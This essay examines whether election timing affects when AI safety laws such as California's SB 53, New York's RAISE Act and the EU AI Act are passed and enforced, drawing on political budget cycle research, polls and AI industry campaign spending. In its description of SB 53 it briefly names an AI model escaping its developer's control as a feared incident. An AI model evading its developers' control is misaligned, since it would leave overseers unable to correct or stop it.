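# Electoral cycles and the timing of AI safety regulation and enforcement

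## The stages of a safety rule and the elections that can interrupt them

An electoral cycle is a regular change in what a government does as an election approaches and passes. Researchers have looked for such cycles in insurance, banking and environmental enforcement, and can now ask whether elections also affect the timing of artificial intelligence (AI) safety rules. Suppose a state official has an AI safety measure ready to sign in early June, and the governor who appointed the official is up for election in November. The measure would require developers to test new models for longer before releasing them, which may delay a product launch or send an investment to another state. Signing in June would give companies the whole campaign in which to complain, while waiting until December would give them almost four years to get used to the measure before the next election.

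The question matters most for a costly rule, meaning one that soon imposes costs on firms, investors or consumers that people can trace to the government that made it. If governments do hold such rules back, the calendar contains electoral windows, which are periods when a given kind of measure is predictably less, or more, likely. Commentators often speak of windows without measuring them. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, described the federal window for AI legislation as narrow because the campaign for the 2026 midterm elections was beginning. That may well have been right, but showing it would require evidence that Congress passes fewer such laws near elections than at other times, and that the elections are the reason.

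### What AI safety laws demand

Most of the American laws concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and the companies that build them. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what they do about those capabilities, how they use outside evaluators, and how they protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Legislators were worried about a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, for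 example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

New York and Illinois legislators reused most of these definitions and changed some of the duties. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its own conclusion. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also sets a 72-hour limit, and from 2028 it requires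 large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the company may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. No other state had required such audits before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

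These rules are not very costly for the largest companies. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Goodwin, 2025). An official worried about an election has more reason to delay a bill like SB 1047 than a requirement to publish documents.

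The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Companies with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide on hiring, credit or policing, have separate duties. They must manage risks, keep logs, check the quality of their data, arrange human oversight and register the system in an EU database.

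The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. In the extreme case, the Commission can order a model off the European market. Such an order, issued a few weeks before a vote, would clearly count as a costly rule.

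### Four points at which timing can shift

**Passing the law.** Legislative leaders decide when a bill comes to a vote, and a governor or president decides whether to sign it and can bargain over its content. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators pass amendments they had already agreed with her, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In the EU, no single person has this power. The Commission proposes a law, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments, must accept it. Each of those governments has its own election calendar.

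**Issuing rules and orders.** A president can act with one signature, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Agencies usually need a law that authorizes them to act, and its wording determines how free they are to decide whether and when to do so. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that will run the RAISE Act may adopt rules "as needed", with no deadline. The European Commission has similar freedom over parts of the AI Act. It can change the list of high-risk uses and move the threshold above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must review the list every year, but it need not change it.

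**Starting the duties.** A law's duties begin to bind on its start date, which can fall long after the signing. Legislators usually write this date into the law, and they can later change it. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the main high-risk duties by 16 months. The law firm Cooley says the primary reason was the lack of finished technical standards, since companies would have had to prove compliance against benchmarks that did not yet exist. A delay like this may suit a politician facing an election even if the election played no part in it.

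**Enforcement.** In California and Illinois, only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties. New York's statute allows the attorney general to sue but does not require it. Voters elect the attorney general in all three states. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines. Christoph points out that the office has to choose between sending routine requests to every company and waiting for a visible failure. It may also open a "structured dialogue" with a company before demanding access to a model or ordering changes, and no fixed timetable governs that choice.

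National authorities do most of the enforcement of the high-risk rules, and national governments decide how quickly to set up those authorities. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name them. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission's list of national contact points had eight of a possible 27 entries in March 2026.

Delaying a safety rule tends to take fewer people as the rule moves through these stages. Stalling a popular bill takes the leadership of a chamber or a governor willing to veto it in public, while one prosecutor may be able to stall an investigation by leaving a file unopened. Later delays are also harder for the public to see. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and officials publish only anonymised summaries once a year, so an outsider could not tell whether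 an attorney general had received a serious report in September and put it aside until after the vote. Researchers can find the exact day a bill was signed, but when nobody brought a case, they have to infer the delay from the pattern of cases that were brought.

### The electoral calendar

| When | Who faces the voters |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | European Parliament |
| November 2024 | US president, House of Representatives, a third of the Senate, 11 governors |
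| November 2025 | Governors of New Jersey and Virginia |
| November 2026 | US House, a third of the Senate, 36 governors, including those of California, New York and Illinois |
| Spring 2027 | President of France |
| During 2027 | Terms end for the parliaments that Italians elected in 2022 and that Spaniards and Poles elected in 2023 |
| Autumn 2027 | Governors of Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi |
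| November 2028 | US president, House, a third of the Senate, 11 governors |
| 2029 | European Parliament |

The table lists elections even when the incumbent, the person or party holding the office, is not running again. Term limits barred Newsom from seeking another term in 2026, while Hochul and Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois both sought one. The Commission's members do not stand for election as commissioners. They take office, with the European Parliament's approval, some months after each parliamentary election, so the 2029 vote affects the AI Office indirectly.

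### Separating the election from everything else

Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter of California's two bills in September 2024, weeks before a presidential election, and signed its successor in September 2025, when no national election was near. This timing fits an electoral cycle, but the successor was also milder and followed another year of debate. Two decisions by one governor are not enough to tell which of these differences led him to sign the second bill.

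Researchers in other fields get around this problem by studying staggered elections, which take place in different years in different places, so places with no election that year can serve as a comparison group. Fixed election dates also help. A British prime minister can choose the date of a general election within a five-year limit, and may choose a time when the economy is doing well. If regulators are less active in the months before the vote, the strong economy could explain it as easily as the election. An American governor can't choose the date, so changes that coincide with the election are much less likely to have determined its timing.

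Here is an invented case. Forty states can each order unsafe ferries out of service. Twenty of them, group A, elect their governors in 2030, and the other twenty, group B, in 2032. The average state issues this many orders:

| | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9 (election year) | 16 |
| Group B | 10 | 11 (election year) |

Looking at only one group can mislead, because ferries everywhere may have been in worse shape in 2032. Group B's orders rose from 10 to 11 in its election year, which on its own would suggest that governors do not hold back. Group A had 9 orders with an election and 16 without, so someone who looked only at that group would attribute the full difference of seven to the election.

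The better method follows the gap between the groups. In 2030 group A issued one order fewer than group B, and in 2032 it issued five more. A bad year for ferries raises both groups alike, so it cancels out of the gap. A lasting difference, such as group A's longer coastline, is part of the gap in both years, so it cancels out of the change. What remains is a swing of six orders, to which two elections contributed: group A's held its figure down in 2030, and group B's held its figure down in 2032. The estimated effect of one election is therefore

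[(9 − 10) − (16 − 11)] / 2 = −3,

or three fewer orders per state.

The estimate assumes that elections have about the same effect in both groups and that nothing else affected only one of them, such as a ferry disaster on group A's coast in 2032. It doesn't show whether governors postponed the three orders or dropped them, but the following year's orders can. If group A issues about three more orders than expected in 2031, its governors were waiting until after the vote. If it issues no extra orders, they dropped the three because of the election, which is worse for ferry passengers.

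The American frontier AI laws do not yet allow such a comparison. California, New York and Illinois all elected their governors and attorneys general on the same day in November 2026, so none could serve as a comparison for the others that year. Europe may eventually allow one, because national authorities in 27 countries will enforce the same high-risk rules while their governments hold elections in different years. This is close to the ferry example, except that many of those governments can call an election early. The main high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, so for now measurements of how elections affect the timing of rules have to come from other fields.

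## Why a government might delay a costly rule, or hurry a popular one

Economists developed the theories about elections and timing to explain why governments might cut taxes, raise spending or let inflation rise as a vote approaches. The theories carry over to regulation because a costly safety rule is a little like a tax, in that people feel the cost soon but notice the benefit later, if at all.

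### Voters with short memories

The economist William Nordhaus proposed the best-known version in 1975. The government in his model cares only about staying in office, and it can lower unemployment for a while by accepting higher inflation later. It therefore stimulates the economy shortly before an election and takes credit for the new jobs. After the election, it turns to austerity to bring inflation down. This raises unemployment again, but the next vote is still years away. Dubois, who reviewed the research that grew out of this idea, describes an economy that rises and falls with the electoral calendar.

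The plan works only if voters judge the government on its recent record and never notice the pattern. Nordhaus (1989) later restated the conclusion that when voters look only backwards, the political system develops a short time horizon and settles into high inflation.

A costly rule fits the same model, except that the bad news comes before the good. Voters have years to forget a testing requirement that a governor signs early in the term, but they will still remember one signed in the summer before the election. The governor therefore has a reason to impose costly rules early and to hold back any that are not ready in time. The governor also has a reason to save good news for the election, so a popular rule that is ready in the first year might wait until the fourth.

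Economists soon objected that voters who had lived through a few of these cycles should expect the next one. Nordhaus had noted that the cycle would disappear from his model once voters understood it. Alesina and Roubini also examined three decades of data from 18 economies in *Political Cycles in OECD Economies* and generally rejected his predictions for output and unemployment.

That failure matters less for regulation than it might seem, because a government can delay a rule just by leaving it unsigned. This is much easier than steering a whole economy so that a boom arrives in the right quarter, as Nordhaus's cycle requires.

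### Voters who cannot see what the government is doing

Rogoff and Sibert (1988), in *Elections and Macroeconomic Policy Cycles*, showed that an electoral cycle can arise even if voters aren't forgetful. In their model, every government must provide the same public services, and a competent government needs less money to do it. The government learns how competent it has been lately before voters do. On election day, voters can judge its recent competence only by their tax bill.

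A low tax bill could mean that the government is efficient, or that it has set taxes too low and will cover the gap after the vote by printing money, which does more damage than the tax would have done. Incumbents therefore have a reason to set taxes too low in an election year. Voters know this and allow for it, but the incumbent can't stop, because a normal tax bill would look like incompetence. In the outcome that Rogoff and Sibert derive, voters judge the government's competence correctly, but the country still suffers the extra inflation.

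The least competent incumbents do not distort policy, because voters would recognise their incompetence anyway, and those of middling competence distort it the most. Incumbents do not distort policy in years without an election, since voters will have learned how competent they are before the next vote.

Rogoff then asked which parts of a budget would suffer. In the model from his *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (1987, published in final form in 1990), voters see taxes and everyday spending before the election but learn about public investment only afterwards. Competent leaders cut taxes, raise visible spending, and take the money from investment. They are more willing to do this because, for any given level of taxes and visible spending, they have more left over to invest, so the last dollar they cut does less harm.

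Safety work has the features that make investment vulnerable in Rogoff's model, though Rogoff does not discuss regulation. A regulator spends money and goodwill now to prevent accidents, and voters cannot see the accidents it prevents. For a few months, a government that holds back a costly rule may look like one that keeps people safe at no expense.

If the cycle arises because voters lack information, better information should weaken it. Rogoff notes that the cycle would vanish if some group that voters trusted could watch the government and tell them what it learned at no cost. That is hard to arrange for the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which keep companies' incident reports out of the public record. The best evidence on this point is about pollution. Boly, Combes and Combes Motel (2018), in *How much does environment pay for politicians?*, found that carbon dioxide emissions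 rose in election years across 76 democracies between 1990 and 2014, and that they rose less where the press was freer and citizens cared more about the environment. But emissions are only an indirect measure of any one government decision, and they also depend on the weather and the economy.

Rogoff also warns that trying to legislate the cycle away could do harm. If a constitutional amendment made leaders commit to their election-year budget a year ahead, voters would lose a way of telling good leaders from bad ones, and leaders could not respond to events in between. An amendment that covered only part of the budget could be worse than none, because leaders would use whatever it had missed, in ways that harm the public more. Similarly, if a law obliges an agency to publish a rule before an election, officials who fear the cost may publish it on time and then enforce it slowly.

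### Issues that decide only a few votes

Most voters do not choose a governor based on AI policy, which raises doubt about whether elections affect the timing of AI rules. Each person has one vote to cover every issue. If hardly anyone votes on environmental protection, gun control or AI safety, a politician should be able to ignore voters on those subjects and listen to lobbyists.

List and Sturm (2006), in *How Elections Matter*, argued that small issues can be the easiest to win votes on. In their model, most people vote on the level of public spending, where the parties' positions are well known. A few people vote only on the environment, with green voters favoring protection and brown voters opposing it. Voters cannot see politicians' own views on the environment, and politicians can serve at most two terms.

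In this argument, a governor who cannot run again does whatever he privately prefers. In his first term, a governor who dislikes environmental protection will still adopt it if the increase in his chance of re-election, multiplied by the value to him of another term, outweighs his reluctance to act against his own views. Green voters are right to vote for him even though he may be pretending, because a governor who has protected the environment is more likely to be sincere about it than a random newcomer. In a state with more brown voters than green ones, a governor who privately favours protection has the same incentive to hold back.

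Term limits make it possible to test this. List and Sturm used data on environmental spending in 48 American states from 1970 to 2000 to compare terms in which the governor could run again with terms in which the law prevented it. They controlled for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, and each state's own trend. They used membership of three environmental organisations as a measure of green voters. Membership ranged from 0.25 percent of the population in Mississippi to just over 2 percent in Vermont. They classed the eight states with the highest membership as green and the rest as brown.

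Where elections were close, governors who could no longer be re-elected spent about 9 percent more on the environment than before in brown states, and about 20 percent less in green states. Both differences shrank as the governor's last victory grew larger, and disappeared when the governor had won about 70 percent of the vote in brown states or 65 percent in green ones. List and Sturm also found significant effects on an index of what it cost firms to comply with each state's environmental rules, which is a closer parallel to a safety rule than spending on parks.

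The reversal between green and brown states is the most persuasive part, since factors that affect all departing governors alike, such as tiredness, can't easily explain it. It also counts against campaign money as the whole explanation. A governor who can't run again no longer needs donations or votes. In green states, the big donors and the voters were on opposite sides. Environmental groups gave $26,856 to candidates for governor in the eight green states in 1998, while electric utilities gave $837,122 and oil and gas companies gave $1,097,620. If governors had been serving donors, they should have become greener once they no longer needed donations, but they became less green. In brown states, votes and money pushed in the same direction, so the result there can't separate their effects.

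List and Sturm's line between green and brown states is arbitrary, and the drop in the green states is no longer statistically significant when they count the top ten states as green instead of the top eight. They also compared whole terms in office, so they showed that the prospect of an election changes policy, but not that policy changes in the months just before one.

Park (2016), in *How Democracy Matters*, argues instead that governors court the median voter, the person in the middle whose support decides a two-party race, and that a committed minority has no special pull. Park found that between 1995 and 2007 Republican governors of Democratic-leaning states spent more on the environment when the state's Democrats in Congress had greener voting records. Park reports that a 1 percent rise in the Democrats' environmental voting score raised spending by 27 percent, but the regression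 uses logarithms of both quantities, so the estimate means a rise of about 0.27 percent. Over the longer period from 1985 to 2007, the estimate specific to those governors is close to zero.

If List and Sturm are right, a few thousand people who vote on AI safety could persuade a governor to sign a bill that the rest of the state ignores. If Park is right, the bill's supporters would need to convince the middle of the electorate. List and Sturm have the stronger evidence, but neither dataset concerns technology.

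### A simple decision rule

The following rule is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It borrows its main ingredients from List and Sturm. An incumbent acts before the election if

R × f × (v − c) + w × H > 0

R is the value the incumbent puts on another term in office, and f is the increase in the chance of winning from one extra percentage point of the vote. By acting before the election, the incumbent gains v points and loses c points. H is the harm the rule prevents by starting now instead of after the election, and w is the weight the incumbent gives to that harm.

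In this example, R is 100, and c and w × H are each 1. In a close race, one extra point might raise the chance of winning by 4 percentage points, so f is 0.04. For a governor with a safe seat, it might raise the chance by only half a percentage point, so f is 0.005.

| Case | f | v | R × f × (v − c) | w × H | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race, unpopular rule | 0.04 | 0.4 | −2.4 | 1 | −1.4 | Delay |
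| Close race, popular rule | 0.04 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | Act |
| Safe seat, unpopular rule | 0.005 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | Act |

The governor in the first row delays the rule despite thinking it is worth having. With these numbers, the governor would not delay it if f were below about 0.017, meaning that an extra point of the vote raised the probability of winning by less than 1.7 percentage points.

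Setting R to zero models a governor who faces a term limit. Only w × H is left, so the governor in the first row now signs the rule, as List and Sturm's governors did in brown states. In the green states, the governor would have to personally dislike the rule, so suppose w × H is −0.5. If the rule is popular and the race is close, the total is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the governor signs it. In the final term the total is −0.5, and the governor doesn't. A term limit may not reduce R to zero, though, because some governors go on to run for the Senate or the presidency and still have voters to think about.

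H depends on how long the wait would be, so the incumbent delays a rule only within a certain window before an election. Suppose the incumbent values the harm prevented at 0.25 for every month the rule is in force. In the close race, the incumbent values the lost votes at 2.4, and so delays whenever the election is less than 9.6 months away. For a November election, a rule that is ready at the start of January goes ahead, and one that is ready at the start of February waits. If voters forget, the window is shorter, because a cost imposed in February will have faded from their minds by November.

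Delay should be more common when races are close, because one more point of support is then more likely to change the result. A governor who trails by 15 points gains almost nothing from one more point and has little reason to delay a costly rule. If the governor gains enough support to make the race nearly level, the temptation to delay grows. Rogoff and Sibert reach a similar result in their model, where greater popularity can increase the election-year distortion when the incumbent's private news is bad.

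Delay should also grow with the visible cost of a rule. c includes only costs that voters notice and blame on the government. The incumbent can also lose votes indirectly, if the companies that have to comply pay for advertising against it.

Officials can time a rule around an election only if they can choose its date. Some dates are fixed by statute, so delay should be concentrated where officials have discretion, as they do in New York's new AI office.

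When v is larger than c, the pattern reverses. Even an incumbent who doesn't care about the harm will want to act before the vote, because the rule wins more support than it loses. Climate policy researchers have looked for this difference by separating hard measures, which compel or tax, from soft ones, which inform or subsidise. Whether an AI safety rule is closer to the first or second row of the table depends on how voters feel about such rules and how much the industry spends against them.

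This decision rule leaves out some things that could matter. If the government waits, an accident in October may lose it more votes than the regulation would have. An incumbent who waits may also lose the election, and the successor may drop the regulation. The incumbent can avoid that by issuing it between the election and the handover, which makes waiting until November safer than it first appears.

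### What happened when researchers tested budgets

The broader theory of electoral cycles has been tested longest on public budgets. Researchers have run more than a thousand regressions on whether governments spend more or tax less around elections. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, reached different conclusions.

The earlier of the two appeared in 2016 and covers 1,198 estimates from 88 articles published between 2000 and 2015. Its author converted every estimate into a partial correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things move together after allowing for other factors. Spending and debt rose around elections, with correlations of about 0.05, and revenue fell, with a correlation of similar size. The budget balance worsened more, with a correlation of about −0.11. Statisticians conventionally treat correlations smaller than 0.10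 in either direction as small. Squaring the correlations shows that elections explain about a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in spending that other factors don't explain, and a little over 1 percent for the balance. The author found signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the cycle remained after adjusting for that.

*Political Budget Cycles* (Mandon and Cazals, 2019) pooled 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found little, if any, systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. It found much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results showing such manipulation, although this bias had shrunk over 25 years of research.

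Selective reporting can make an effect seem real when it doesn't exist. Suppose elections had no influence on spending, and 200 researchers each tested for one using the usual standard, which allows a false positive one time in twenty. About ten would find a significant effect by chance, and about five of those effects would be in the direction the theory predicts. If only those five researchers published, readers would see five studies that all agree.

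Meta-analysts can often detect selective publication by comparing studies of different precision. To count as significant, an estimate has to be roughly twice its standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance. A small study with a standard error of 0.05 needs an estimate of at least 0.10, while a large one with a standard error of 0.02 needs only 0.04. If researchers publish only significant results, small studies therefore report bigger effects than large ones, instead of scattering around the same value as they would if everything were published. Analysts can extend the trend from small to large studies to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

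The two conclusions are closer than they sound, because an effect of 0.05 is already near zero and any further correction could remove it. Mandon and Cazals focused on national elections, while the 2016 analysis also included mayoral and state elections, where it found larger spending cycles than in national ones. The 2016 analysis checked for bias partly by using journal rankings, which may not remove much of the bias if highly ranked journals are also more likely to publish striking results. Mandon and Cazals's own answer changed with the sample. Their earlier working paper, *Political Budget Cycles*, drew on more than 1,700 regressions from 57 studies and concluded that leaders do manipulate budgets, though less than scholars had claimed.

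An average across countries can also hide cycles that occur in only some of them. *Political budget cycles in new versus established democracies* traced the rise in deficits mainly to countries that had recently become democratic, while Boly and colleagues found their rise in emissions only in established democracies. They suggest that experienced voters punish deficits, so governments in older democracies shift money towards things voters will notice without changing the total.

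This history is a reason for caution about studies of election timing in regulation. Far fewer people have studied bank and insurance supervision than public budgets, so there may be too few results to detect selective reporting even if it is common. A single study that finds a large drop in enforcement before elections probably overstates it somewhat. Studies are more credible when the election dates were fixed in advance, and when the theory predicted a pattern that would be hard to produce by trying many specifications, such as List and Sturm's reversal between green and brown states.

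Still, regulatory cycles need not be small just because budget cycles are. Earlier work on term limits, which List and Sturm cite, found that governors who could not run again changed total spending and taxes by only 1 to 2 percent. Many of List and Sturm's own estimates for environmental spending show changes of more than 10 percent. They suspect that moving money within a budget is easier than changing its size, and leaving a rule unsigned for two months is easier still. The 2016 meta-analysis gives some reason for doubt, since it found weaker cycles in narrow categories such as education or construction than in total spending.

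It also found that studies using monthly or quarterly figures reported larger spending cycles than studies using annual ones. American elections fall in early November, so a governor who delays a signing from October to December moves it past the vote without changing the annual count.

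## What AI safety rules cost and win at the polls

The decision rule for a governor weighing a costly regulation used invented values for v, the points of vote share gained by acting before an election, and c, the points lost. Opinion polls, campaign spending and the 2026 midterm elections give some idea of the real values for AI. Most Americans want more regulation but vote mainly on other things, while a few companies and investors care a great deal and have money to spend.

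### What people tell pollsters

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought it was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

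In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same week, 86 percent of adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, and 9 percent opposed them. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Almost three-quarters were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

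Other pollsters get similar answers with different questions. Our World in Data (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. Pew Research Center has asked the same question since 2021, and the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent that year to 52 percent in June 2026. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 percent of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

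A governor in a tight race cares most about swing voters, and they seem to share other voters' support for AI regulation. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), reported that 81 percent of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails on AI and 6 percent preferred no regulation. In toss-up House districts the split was 81 to 8. The 81 percent figure is a poor guide to how many voters would back a particular bill, because AIPI campaigns for regulation and few people would choose "no regulation" of anything that worries them.

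### How much the issue counts in the voting booth

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list. In the autumn of 2026, 1 percent named computers or technology, while 31 percent named an economic problem (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*). Voters also gave priority to the economy when Pew Research Center asked what candidates for Congress should talk about, and many mentioned prices (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). The economy was the main concern in NBC's exit polls too, according to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* (2026).

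These results seem to conflict with a May Fox News poll reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). Forty percent of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent called it very urgent. But a voter can call many issues urgent in the same interview. Gallup asks people to choose among issues, which is closer to what they do with a single vote.

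Gallup's 1 percent probably understates AI's total weight. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so a person who fears losing a job to a chatbot, or who blames a data centre for an electricity bill, may well be counted among the 31 percent. The same figure could overstate how many people vote on frontier AI safety in particular.

Five weeks before the midterms, 71 percent of registered voters in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But real candidates also differ on health care, immigration and party, and this result doesn't show how many voters would change their vote over AI.

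In the same poll, the pollsters asked voters which party would do a better job on seven issues. On AI, 16 percent had no opinion, compared with 4 to 6 percent on each of the other six. This suggests that many people had not yet connected AI with either party. Among those who answered, Democrats led by 42 percent to 29.

AP-NORC found almost no Democratic lead on AI that same week. In its poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Quinnipiac counted voters as seeing no difference only if they volunteered that answer, and 13 percent did. It also interviewed registered voters, while AP-NORC interviewed all adults. A lead that depends this much on the wording is weak, and a governor of either party could probably still win credit for a safety law. The voters most worried about AI lean Democratic, though. In YouGov's *Many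 Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

As a rough estimate, suppose that Gallup's 1 percent vote on AI safety alone and favour a new safety law by 86 to 9, like the public in the Quinnipiac poll, with the other 5 percent splitting evenly. A governor who signs the law then wins 88.5 percent of this group. If half of them would have voted for the governor anyway, signing adds 38.5 percent of 1 percent, or about 0.4 points, to the governor's vote share.

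An effect of 0.4 points is small, but it could decide a very close race. List and Sturm found that governors changed environmental policy in states where only about 2 percent of the population or less belonged to the main environmental groups. Those groups told their members what the governor had done. Supporters of AI regulation will need similar organisations, because a governor who quietly leaves a bill unsigned until December may lose no votes if nobody notices.

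### The industry's campaign money

Companies can raise c with hostile advertising. In American federal elections, they pay for it mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not give the money to a candidate's campaign.

Super PACs focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on the 2026 congressional races by the eve of New York's 23 June congressional primary, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*. The total comes from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign spending through federal filings. It doesn't include the summer and autumn, when general-election campaigns do most of their advertising.

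A network called Leading the Future spent the most, $23.5 million. Its main funders are Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The network wants national standards in place of differing state laws, and it opposes politicians whose policies it thinks would stifle innovation. Super PACs affiliated with Public First, which supports stronger regulation, spent $16.6 million. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit.

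Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, set up the Public First groups (Urwin, *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*). The nonprofit among them does not have to name its donors, and Anthropic's gift is public because the company chose to announce it. Federal filings therefore show what the super PACs spent but may not show where all the money originally came from.

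About a third of the $43.3 million went into the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025. Super PACs tied to OpenAI's investors attacked him and super PACs backed by Anthropic defended him. The two sides together spent more than $15 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, put nearly $2 million into supporting Bores through his own super PAC.

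An early advertisement by Bores's opponents warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and crush innovation. The ad disputed which government should regulate AI and avoided attacking regulation itself, which most voters want. Michigan Public's report suggested that the many ads and mailers had mainly made Bores better known in a crowded field.

Whether Bores won or lost, the result could not show how the RAISE Act affected his vote, because no one can observe how he would have done without sponsoring it. Both sides spent millions, several other candidates were competing for the same voters, and the district has the highest income per person in the country. He was also running for a new office, so his race is weak evidence of when a sitting governor would choose to sign a bill.

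The race does show that sponsoring a safety law can attract millions of dollars of hostile advertising, even when the law mostly requires disclosure. It can also attract supportive spending. Public First planned television ads thanking Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican running for governor of Tennessee, for her work on technology policy, and another campaign for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Ricketts won in November, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), but he might have won without any ads about AI.

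The money may matter most when it influences politicians without being spent. Molly White, a researcher who criticises the technology industry, told NPR that the super PACs wanted to send a message to other candidates who might support or oppose stricter rules. Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million by June, about $50 million of which it had not yet spent on congressional races. Campaign finance filings don't record when a governor shelves a bill for fear of that money, so the declared totals could understate the industry's influence.

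State officials also have reason to worry. Leading the Future funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida. Meta is financing super PACs to influence AI policy in California and Texas. Meta and Google have also backed another super PAC that focuses on California legislative elections.

The AI industry's pressure on officials rises before an election and continues afterwards. Waiting until after the vote to act on AI safety protects an official from campaign ads, but not from lobbying. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, a year without a national election, according to Issue One, a group that seeks to reduce the influence of money in politics.

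### Share prices, electricity bills and jobs

A safety rule can also lose votes by hurting the economy, or by seeming to. NPR credited the AI industry with most of the recent stock market gains and a sizable part of American economic growth. A rule that visibly slowed the industry could therefore affect voters' savings, including those of people who have never used a chatbot.

Democrats gained seven Senate seats and control of the chamber in the midterms on 3 November. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democratic victory would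 slow data centre construction.

Only the last of these concerns the election, and nobody can tell from one day's prices how much of the fall it caused. The index ended that day about 12 percent below its October record. It must already have been about 7 percent below it before trading opened, so investors had begun selling earlier.

If the election did play a part, investors were reacting to the prospect of limits on construction. That is a risk for an incumbent who wants to impose such limits late in a campaign, because the announcement alone might move the market before any project stops. But voters might as easily blame the companies for borrowing too much as blame the rule.

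Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI models, use a lot of electricity and push local politics the other way. In March, 65 percent of adults opposed having one built in their community and 24 percent supported it, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) put opposition at 72 percent by late September and linked the backlash to rising electricity prices. Many candidates from both parties campaigned against the expansion of AI.

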